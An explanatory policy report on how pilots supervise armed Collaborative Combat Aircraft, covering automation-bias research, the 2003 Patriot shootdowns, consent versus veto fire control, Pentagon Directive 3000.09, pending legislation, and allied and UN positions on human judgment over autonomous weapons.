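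*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) turns this observation into a new model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its user thinks it can. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The new model implies that this error grows as the user's estimate gets further from the truth.

For a CCA, the error could go in either direction. If an aircraft can manage alone for 60 seconds but its pilot trusts it for only 20, the pilot's fan-out is three instead of seven. If another pilot leaves each CCA alone for 60 seconds when it can manage only 20, that pilot appears to supervise seven aircraft, but only by checking them too rarely, and each one spends 40 of every 70 seconds performing below standard.

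### The ratios that officials and companies have named

The Air Force has not published how many CCAs it expects one pilot to control. Trevithick says the current figure is not entirely clear and that past proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, started in 2023 with a figure of at least two per fighter. Janes' *Aiming high* quotes him calling the planning number "somewhat arbitrary", and by September 2024 Janes reported that he was talking about more than three to five.

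Lockheed Martin has named the largest numbers of aircraft for one pilot to supervise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs* quotes John Clark of Lockheed's Skunk Works, who in September 2024 described a control station for a pilot to fly a fighter while interacting with four to eight CCAs. The magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported in January 2025 that the Air Force had also raised its expectations.

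| When | Who | CCAs per crewed fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank | Six or seven |
| March 2023 | Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command | One, before pilots try two or more |
| March 2023 | Frank Kendall | At least two |
| September 2024 | Frank Kendall | More than three to five |
| September 2024 | John Clark, Lockheed Martin | Four to eight |
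| January 2025 | Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive | Up to eight, "already" |
| January 2025 | Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, Air Force director of force design | More than expected, exact number classified |

Taiclet's claim that an F-35 can control eight drones could be true of its radios and software even if a pilot could not manage that many. Lockheed Martin also had a commercial interest, since it hoped to sell the Air Force both the control equipment and later CCAs. Kunkel had no such interest and cited tests and simulations, but without published results, outsiders can't tell what the pilots in the simulations had to do.

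If each interaction takes ten seconds and no CCA has to wait for attention, a pilot controlling eight of them needs to be able to leave each one alone for 70 seconds at a time. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, the required interval rises to 150 seconds. Leaving a CCA alone for that long seems realistic on the way to a fight, but much less so once missiles are in the air.

Larger ratios are more believable when a person can give orders to groups. The older formulas assume that a person deals with one machine at a time, which *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a recent dissertation, identifies as one of their flaws. A pilot who sends eight CCAs north in two groups of four has two things to keep track of. The German pilots who tested the mission planner usually preferred such team orders. Four CCAs can share one order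 to move, but if they propose shots at four different aircraft, someone has to judge whether each target has been identified correctly.

In flight tests so far, pilots have controlled only a few drones at once. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled one YFQ-44A, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a test in the spring with one F-35 and one MQ-20. In July 2025 the Air Force announced that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, experimental drones made by Kratos, during air combat training. In a simulator, Navy F-35 pilots have used tablets to control several CCAs at once, according to *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*.

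### Cropsey's warning

In December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey told a military simulation conference that a "massive cognitive load" was "literally overwhelming" operators' ability to do everything the Air Force needed in real time. Trevithick, who reported the remarks, notes that Cropsey was speaking generally at that point. Cropsey then said of CCAs that the service would have to make a very complex battle space simple for the person using it. Once everything is connected, he said, "we risk drowning people in the data" unless the Air Force is careful.

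Kunkel had sounded much more optimistic in January 2025. He said that fairly simple software had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use CCAs very effectively, and that larger ratios were therefore possible. Experience since then may have changed minds, but the two generals may also have been describing different work. Kunkel was talking about how easily a pilot can direct the aircraft, while Cropsey was worried about how much information the pilot receives from them and from other sensors. Giving a group of CCAs one order instead of four reduces the work of directing them, but each additional CCA still adds another set of sensors.

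Cropsey wants the choice of what to shoot to become "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight. He compared the ideal system to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. However, someone who taps the wrong icon on a phone usually finds out at once and can go back, while a pilot who approves the wrong target may not find out until the missile hits.

A simple display can also speed up a decision without making it easier to get right. If the screen shows a red symbol and a button, the pilot may need two seconds instead of ten, and the fan-out formula then gives a higher estimate of how many aircraft that pilot can supervise. But the pilot has saved those eight seconds by not looking at the evidence. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, suggest that direct brain-computer links could relieve crowded cockpit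 screens. Such links might reduce the time spent reading the screen and pressing buttons, but the pilot would still need time to think.

### Accepting what the software recommends

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Complacency, a closely related problem, is paying less attention to a machine because it usually works. Cowen and Williams treat them as one problem and blame it on monotony, fatigue, boredom and long stable periods with few critical decisions. A CCA operator on patrol could easily spend hours in those conditions before having only a few seconds to make a critical decision.

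In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half of the students also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed a response. When the aid missed an event, the students using it caught only 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

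Experience does not seem to prevent this. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none. If CCA pilots misremembered evidence in the same way, asking them after a wrongful shot whether the evidence had looked convincing would reveal little.

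In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a study much closer to the CCA case, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for controlling four CCAs. Half were pilots with military backgrounds, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defenses, and had to decide which of five tracks in each mission were real targets and which were decoys.

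The software combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for every track. A score above 80 percent amounted to a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score against individual CCAs' readings, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

Scielzo and Lin controlled when the scores were wrong. One mission had good recommendations throughout, and another had bad ones throughout. A third had three good recommendations followed by two bad, and a fourth had three bad followed by two good. The paper's schedule of missions doesn't quite match this description, but its trust ratings do. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 on the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 on the two that began with bad ones.

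Participants were right to trust accurate software more. Worryingly, their trust did not change significantly when the accuracy changed partway through a mission. Software that was right about the first three targets and wrong about the next two kept most of their trust, even though they were receiving reports of their own mistakes. A pilot in combat would often get such reports much later or not at all.

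Bad recommendations also made participants worse at telling targets from decoys. Participants followed the software less often on missions that began badly, so they were not accepting everything it recommended. But they could see the raw sensor readings for every track, and if they had checked them well enough, bad recommendations would have done little harm to their accuracy.

The conditions were fairly easy. Five tracks in 15 minutes leaves three minutes for each, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that steering around hostile boats, which they added to raise workload, was not demanding enough. On one mission, participants who reported a higher workload identified tracks less accurately, but this pattern did not appear reliably on the others. The pilots were more inclined than the non-pilots to trust technology in general. However, the pilots averaged 50 years old and the non-pilots 33, so either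 age or flying experience could explain the difference.

### Losing track while monitoring

Checking a recommendation is harder for someone who has only been watching. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who later became the Air Force's chief scientist, studied this with Esin Kiris in 1995. They gave people a navigation task and varied how much a computer expert system did. Some people worked without it and some received its advice. For others, the system acted only with their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or acted entirely on its own.

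When the expert system failed and the participants had to decide for themselves, those who had lost awareness of the situation took longer. They had generally seen the same information as everyone else but understood less of what it meant. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants probably lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working through a problem to passively observing the system's solution.

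In a 2017 review, Endsley called the wider pattern the automation conundrum. The more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it goes wrong and be able to take over. Better CCA software could therefore make fewer errors while leaving the operator less able to catch those that remain.

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared consent, veto and manual control in 2002. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets, with computer advice that was right either 100 or 95 percent of the time. Consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two methods. This experiment and Endsley's are both old and did not use fighter pilots, but they suggest that people stay more involved when they have to act than when they are allowed to object.

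Pilots can act without checking, though. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine did act, and in the terms used for CCAs they gave consent. A pilot whose consent is required can make the same kind of mistake by approving a bad shot, while a pilot with a veto can make the opposite kind by failing to stop one. The 1999 experiment found many errors of both kinds, but they arose from different events, so its percentages can't be used to judge which mode is safer.

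No published experiment appears to have compared consent with veto among fighter pilots who direct CCAs and have to catch wrong targets. Such an experiment would not be hard to design, because Scielzo and Lin's simulator already includes the aircraft, decoys and faulty recommendations. The simulator would mainly need a version in which the CCAs attack unless the pilot objects, and the pilot has less time for each track.

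### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies radar tracks and recommends engagements, and in automatic mode it can also fire unless the crew intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and therefore a threat to the battery. The aircraft did not reply to a coded query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

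British investigators found several causes. The software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider radar picture that might have shown them a friendly jet returning home. The crew's training had concentrated on recognizing threats and given too little attention to spotting false alarms.

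On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes an officer ordering the launchers to "ready" so that the battery would be prepared to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the crew expected the system to wait for one more human decision, but its default was to fire without one.

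Hayhurst and colleagues attribute the Patriot cases to excess trust, which they say made a human-in-the-loop system fully autonomous in practice. They also cite research that found poor understanding of the system, too little time to deliberate, inadequate training and the pressure of combat. Trust was clearly part of the problem, since the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board, found in 2005 that crews had been trained to rely on the software. But it seems unfair to put most of the blame on the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado. The system had misclassified the aircraft, a query had gone unanswered, and the crew had about a minute to act. More skepticism would have helped only if they had also had a way to check the classification.

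False alarms were especially dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt the software when it recommended firing, even if they had found it almost always right about the tracks on their screen.

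CCAs over a crowded sea could face a similar problem, with airliners and friendly fighters far outnumbering enemy aircraft. The Patriot crews also had advantages that a CCA operator might lack. They sat in a van on the ground with no aircraft to fly, and in the Tornado case they had one suspicious track to think about.

### Four proposals at once

Suppose an F-22 pilot controls four CCAs, and an enemy formation comes into range of all four at once. Each CCA proposes a shot at a different track. The pilot needs six seconds to judge each proposal properly, but all four firing windows close after ten seconds.

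The pilot finishes judging the first proposal after six seconds. Judging the next one would take until the 12-second mark, which is two seconds too late, so the pilot judges one of the four proposals under either mode. The other three CCAs hold their fire if they need consent, but if they need only the absence of a veto, they fire at three aircraft that no human has judged.

The harm in each case depends on the software's accuracy. If it misidentifies one aircraft in 20, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three unjudged shots is aimed at the wrong aircraft is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14 percent. Under consent that risk is zero, but the team will on average have passed up shots at nearly three enemy aircraft, any of which may fire first.

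The pilot also has reason to check different proposals under the two modes. With consent, the pilot can best use the six seconds to check the most dangerous enemy, because failing to fire at it would put the team at the greatest risk. With a veto, the pilot should check the most doubtful identification, because the other three missiles will launch anyway. A display that always put the most threatening track at the top would therefore suit consent but could mislead a pilot who had only a veto.

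Pilots will probably try to get through all four proposals in time by giving each one 2.5 seconds. Under consent, they could end up approving all four based on little more than the software's recommendation, and the result would be close to that of a veto. Adding CCAs gives the team more missiles but makes this problem worse, because the pilot still has time to judge only one proposal. If eight CCAs made proposals together, seven would go unjudged.

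Designers could give a pilot with a veto a single button that holds every pending shot. A pilot who pressed it within the ten seconds would in effect switch the team to consent and could then judge the tracks one by one. The button would not help a pilot who never noticed the messages, and unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Designers could also have the software keep renewing proposals under consent until the pilot had judged them all. That would take 24 seconds, during which two formations closing at 600 meters per second would get about 14 kilometers nearer each other.

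## What the rules require

No federal law or Pentagon-wide policy settles whether a CCA should shoot or hold fire when the pilot runs out of time to decide. The Air Force has promised that CCAs will hold fire, which is the strictest American rule on the question but also the easiest to change.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, designers must build weapons that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that this requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, although people often think a human has to approve each shot. The primer also states that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

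In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that the right level of judgment could differ between weapons, types of warfare, and functions of the same weapon. A CCA might need very little human judgment over where it searches and a great deal over what it shoots.

A commander can also exercise this judgment well before the shot. A commander who authorizes a CCA to attack one type of bomber for ten minutes, far from airline routes and with software that testers have found reliable, has arguably exercised enough judgment. The same order over a busy strait might not meet the standard. Depending on the circumstances, the standard can therefore be met with a human consenting to each shot, with a human able to veto it, or with neither.

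This flexibility is well justified because the directive also covers ships' defensive guns, which may have to fire before a sailor can react. But Arms Control Today points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and it is hard to name a CCA setting that the phrase plainly rules out. Perhaps the best candidate is a setting that gives the operator two seconds to veto an attack over a crowded strait. Even then, the Air Force could reply that a commander exercised judgment by choosing that setting. A standard this loose may suit a whole department, but the Air Force could set minimum times and maximum areas for a single type of aircraft.

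The directive's more specific requirements may constrain CCAs more. Trained operators must be able to understand the displays readily. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and must retest it when its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

Airworthiness checks do not cover whether mission software can tell a fighter from an airliner. Retesting partly fills that gap, but it also limits how much time the Air Force can save with replaceable software. Engineers may be able to load a new program in an afternoon, while testing whether decoys fool it will take much longer.

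### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding. A working group that includes the department's lawyers and its chief weapons tester advises these officials.

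The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need" but cannot waive the separate check that the weapon is lawful. Weapons that don't need senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including its standard of human judgment.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. The answers in the right-hand column are inferences, because the department has not published a ruling on CCAs.

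| Exempt weapons | Could the exemption cover a CCA? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | Yes, if an operator selects every target or target group |
| Operator-supervised weapons for local defense of bases and platforms against very fast or massed attacks on them | Probably not for most CCA missions, which take place far from what the team is protecting |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles | Possibly, if the CCA is defending itself or another drone |
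| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers | Yes, if the CCA only jams |

Only the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could let a CCA fire without senior review when its operator has just a veto. Suppose an enemy fighter has shot at a CCA, and the CCA's software will shoot back unless its operator objects within ten seconds. An operator with a working link and enough time to react can stop the shot, so the CCA may count as operator-supervised. The CCA is also defending an uncrewed vehicle, because it is defending itself.

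The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies. A crewed fighter probably does too, because armed forces usually treat a vehicle as equipment even when people are inside it. But the directive does not appear to settle the point, and a lawyer could reasonably object that destroying a fighter will often kill its pilot.

The scope of "defending" is also unclear. The exemption for bases and platforms covers only local defense against attacks that leave little time or arrive in large numbers, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not seem to repeat that limit. The Air Force might therefore argue that a CCA is defending itself when it fires at an enemy 50 kilometers away that has not yet fired. But a CCA protecting the F-22 beside it would fall outside this exemption, because the F-22 has a pilot. If that reading is right, the Air Force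 would need more approvals for software that defends a piloted aircraft than for software that defends a drone.

A CCA carrying both kinds of software might still avoid senior review. When attacking, it would engage only targets its operator had selected, which is semi-autonomous. When defending itself, it would select its own targets subject to a human veto, which could fall under the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon might reject this argument because the same missiles and sensors would serve both purposes, but there are no published decisions from which outsiders could tell. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

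### A promise, a directive and a statute

A rule that is easy to change gives consent little protection. The Air Force's promise, the directive and the law differ greatly in how hard they are to change.

| Rule | What it requires of an armed CCA | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force commitment | A human operator decides on each weapon release | Air Force leaders, or anyone above them | Potentially within days |
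| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment, testing, and senior review of some autonomous weapons | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense, on the president's orders if need be | Potentially weeks, though the first full revision took more than ten years |
| Statute now in force | Reports and notices to Congress about autonomous weapons and the directive | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Usually months, often through the yearly defense bill |

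The Air Force made its commitment in the press release about the first missile shot. The commitment may be based on an internal order, but the service could withdraw it publicly with another press release. The freedom it gained by doing so would depend on which step it wanted to automate.

If the Air Force let CCAs release missiles unless an operator vetoed the launch, but operators still selected every target, the aircraft could remain semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If the software also selected the targets, senior officials would have to approve the change unless an exemption applied. The directive therefore gives some protection to human target selection, but much less to human consent before release.

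Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions, which require the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year through 2029 on approved and deployed autonomous weapons, and notify Congress when the department waives senior review. None of them requires the Pentagon to wait for Congress's approval or the Air Force to report dropping its promise about CCAs.

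### The overdue rewrite

The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a rewrite of the directive by September 3, 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time by requiring yearly reviews. No new edition appears to have been published. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new edition without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so even a published directive might not contain all the relevant rules.

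Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text remains the best public guide. The memorandum gives some idea of what may follow. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed."

A working veto would meet that definition. Consent would too, but the definition does not require it. Corrective action could even mean fixing the software after a bad shot. Under the memorandum, the new directive must also ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. A commander could meet that requirement by authorizing a CCA to fire unless a human vetoes the shot.

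Companies probably could not preserve a consent requirement if the government wanted to remove it. The memorandum bars them from keeping the ability to disable a military AI system, or to change it materially without the government's approval. A mission-software company could still deliver a program that always waited for consent, but it could not keep a remote lock to enforce that setting later.

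Contract terms offer little more protection. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic then refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

### What the bills in Congress would add

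Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4682, on June 4, the day before Trump signed the memorandum. The bill would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, which it defines partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" that use. This describes a veto, so a CCA that waited for consent would satisfy it, but one that fired unless its operator objected could too.

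Kelly's bill would also require weapons to give operators enough information about their status and decision logic to oversee them. Each weapon would record the data it used to choose targets, its reasoning and the operator's actions. For a CCA, such a record could show that a pilot approved a shot half a second after the proposal appeared, which would be strong evidence that the pilot had not checked it.

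The requirements are broadly qualified. The design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the phrase "when appropriate given system design" appears four times. One rule calls for fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams the weapon. That could work for a system with a crew nearby, but nobody can take manual control of a CCA whose links are down. The qualification probably exempts CCAs from this rule, but requiring jammed CCAs to stop selecting new targets would have been more useful.

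The bill would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to certify any weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets "without human supervision" before the military fielded it. Testers would try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon, and would test it again after any significant software update. A CCA that could fire only under an operator's veto might avoid certification because it would always be supervised. A CCA that could still select targets after losing its link would seem to need certification. The bill would not prohibit weapons built to intercept incoming threats as long as humans supervised them.

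The bill's most useful proposal for CCAs may be a central database of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Bad proposals that pilots rejected could therefore be used to evaluate the software. Where operators had only a veto, the database could also show how often they stopped a shot just in time. The Air Force would need such figures to compare the two modes fairly. Outsiders currently have none, and might still have none if the database were classified.

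The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy. The text borrows heavily from Kelly and mostly follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would add a section on autonomous weapons to the permanent military code. The draft would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safes, and keep records of target selection. It would also write the senior review into law, so a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive.

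The committee's draft still would not require consent, and it encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Much would depend on the operational testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. This would add to the office's work, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut its funds by two-thirds, leaving it with far fewer people.

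The House version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon but covers more kinds of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend the directive to software that recommends engagements or otherwise influences decisions to use force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". A CCA's mission software would then be covered whenever it recommended a shot, even if a pilot made the final decision. This is sensible, given how readily people in experiments followed bad recommendations.

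Representative Tom Barrett offered a shorter rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would ban the use of AI in "offensive lethal force by autonomous weapon systems without appropriate levels of human judgment", and would define those weapons as the directive or its successor does. Even if enacted, it would probably change little for CCAs, because it leaves "appropriate" undefined, does not cover defensive shots, and would let the Pentagon change what the rule covers by rewriting its own definition.

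Neither chamber's version had become law by early December. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A week earlier, a vote to open debate on the Senate's bill had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise since September, but a floor vote was unlikely before December, according to a November assessment in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

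The main disputes over the bill concern total spending and the war with Iran, but other parts were also unsettled. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was still planning in December to work with Congress on powers for a new autonomous warfare command.

If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the Senate language, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, so the provisions would have a good chance of returning. President Trump could still veto them. Even if enacted, the current version would let the Pentagon choose between requiring human consent and relying on a human veto.

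### Australia, Britain and France

America's allies have adopted similarly flexible standards. In 2019 Australia gave the UN talks a paper on its "system of control", in which people control a weapon through measures that include legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and supervision in use. The system can include human approval of each shot but does not require it. An operator authorized the MQ-28 to fire in Australia's missile test, but this does not establish that Australian policy would require such authorization in a war.

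Britain's policy, published in 2022, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising a weapon as it operates, or by setting its limits beforehand. The second option could allow a CCA to fire without a person approving the shot, and perhaps without anyone being able to veto it. This matters less for Britain's StormShroud, a drone that jams radars to support crewed fighters and carries no missiles, but it would matter for an armed successor.

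France, which is developing a combat drone to fly with its Rafale fighter, rejects "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, but that category is narrower than it sounds. In 2021, its Defence Ethics Committee objected to weapons that could set or change the terms of their own mission without human approval. It accepted weapons that carried out tasks assigned by a commander, such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and place and subject to safeguards. A French CCA that fired unless someone vetoed the shot could fall into the accepted group.

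An allied operator who takes over an American CCA could therefore comply with national policy in either mode. All three allies could still require consent through their rules of engagement, which they rarely publish.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. About 30 countries want to ban autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban, and decisions under the treaty require consensus.

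Drafts that the negotiators discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would have required states to limit a weapon's targets, area and period of operation where necessary to comply with the law of war. A CCA that fires only with a human's consent could meet such a requirement, but so could one that fires unless a human vetoes it, if it operates within a small area for a few minutes. The drafts would still leave governments to argue over whether a brief chance to object was enough for "control", although that word may sound stricter than the American "judgment".

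The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states agreed to be bound by it, and would bind only the states that joined. So no agreement reached at that conference could yet require any state to keep a human in the loop.

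## The argument for replacing consent with a veto

The Air Force has promised that a human will decide on every missile a CCA fires. People who doubt that this promise could survive a major war usually rely on some of the following claims, which together make an argument for a veto:

1. Air combat will become too fast for a human to approve each shot.
2. Jamming will cut the link that carries the approval.
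3. One person cannot approve shots for many aircraft at once.
4. Opponents will not make their own aircraft wait for a human.
5. So air forces must let CCAs fire unless a human stops them.

No official seems to have made the whole argument in public. Generals, analysts and doctrine writers have made parts of it, often to support something else, such as buying more CCAs.

### Speed

Most of the evidence that humans are too slow comes from dogfights. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The pilot lost every round, and lost faster than the rival programs had, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power center. The Air Force then put similar software into the X-62A Vista, a modified F-16. By May 2024 the aircraft had flown about two dozen AI-controlled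 dogfights, and some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, Fortune (2024) reported. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, cited "inherent limitations on human beings" in an interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine and said that once machines can do a job better, "the machines are going to do the job."

*Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers, points out that the AlphaDogfight software knew its opponent's exact position, speed and direction at all times, while the human did not. In the X-62A flights, the opposing aircraft also supplied an uninterrupted feed of data about itself, which no enemy will do.

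The dogfights therefore show that software can maneuver faster than a person once it knows where the enemy is, but not that it can identify an unknown aircraft faster, which takes up much of the time beyond visual range. A faster computer doesn't speed up a distant transponder's reply or a report about which airfield the aircraft came from. JAPCC suggests that a contest beyond visual range might have gone even worse for the pilot, partly because deception and electronic warfare matter so much there. But they could just as easily favor the pilot, since deception corrupts the data that the software needs.

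Supporters of a veto can reply that seconds still matter after identification. If two groups of aircraft close at 600 meters per second, a pilot who takes ten seconds to approve a shot lets them get six kilometers nearer, and the enemy may fire first. But the pilot can often consent early, by naming a track at 100 kilometers and letting the CCA fire when the target comes within range. Early consent doesn't help when an enemy first appears at close range.

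A more basic problem is that a pilot who has no time to approve a shot also has no time to judge whether to veto it. If combat is always too fast for pilots to approve shots, that supports taking the human out of the loop altogether.

Speed also leaves less time to catch bad information. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes a dispute over a missile attack that killed 175 people at a school in Iran. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, said that people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal." He argued that a Pentagon targeting system had relied on records from when the school was part of a military compound.

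### An incoming missile and a distant aircraft

The speed premise is most convincing when a missile is perhaps five seconds from hitting the CCA or an aircraft beside it. The missile has nobody aboard, and few other objects move so fast toward a particular aircraft. Cowen and Williams, who otherwise prefer consent, make an exception for cases like this. Ground-based air defenses have long had automatic modes in which people supervise and can abort an attack, as Hayhurst and colleagues describe.

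Even here, the software has to identify the object correctly as a missile. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the jet as a missile. A rule that allowed automatic fire only at objects flying faster than 1,000 meters per second would have spared the Tornado, which could not fly that fast, but it would also prevent automatic fire at slower missiles. A CCA can avoid some of this risk by turning away or jamming the missile's radar, neither of which requires permission to use a weapon.

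Shooting back at the aircraft that launched the missile is a different decision. That aircraft may be 50 kilometers away with a pilot aboard, and others may be in the same direction from the CCA, so the team has to work out which one fired.

Browne and colleagues write that at such distances, displays may confuse friends with enemies and show aircraft that don't exist, while the enemy tries to make these errors worse. An experienced pilot can realize that the picture makes no sense and look for more information. Image-recognition software under attack, they write, by contrast often reports high confidence in wrong answers.

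Their overall conclusion that these limits are closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles seems too pessimistic. Driverless taxis, one of their examples of a stalled technology, now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But the missile tests since their article appeared don't refute their point about identification, because both American CCAs fired at simulated targets, and in Australia a crewed fighter found the target.

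### Jamming

The jamming premise has solid support. Hayhurst and colleagues expect China to disrupt the data that American air operations depend on, and quote a Chinese deception strategy of "hide the real and inject the false." Aerospace America rules out remote piloting for future combat drones because even a brief break in the link could make a mission fail.

A CCA that needs consent for each shot is less fragile than a remotely piloted drone because it can fly without the link, but losing the link takes away much of its value as a weapon. In 2023 Air Force leaders wanted CCAs that could operate "untethered". By late 2024 they wanted tight control over line-of-sight links, and Kendall said that a CCA that lost contact would by default return to base, "which takes them out of the fight." Browne and colleagues, who quote him, add that an enemy would have a strong incentive to attack the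 controlling aircraft. Shooting down one F-22 could also remove its four CCAs from the battle.

But a veto travels over the same link as consent. If jamming cuts that link, a CCA that fires unless stopped has no human in or on the loop, because nobody can stop it. Designers could prevent this by letting the CCA fire only while it has confirmed contact with its operator, but jamming would then keep it from firing, just as it does under consent. Without a link, the CCA can only hold fire, use a permission given earlier, or shoot without human control.

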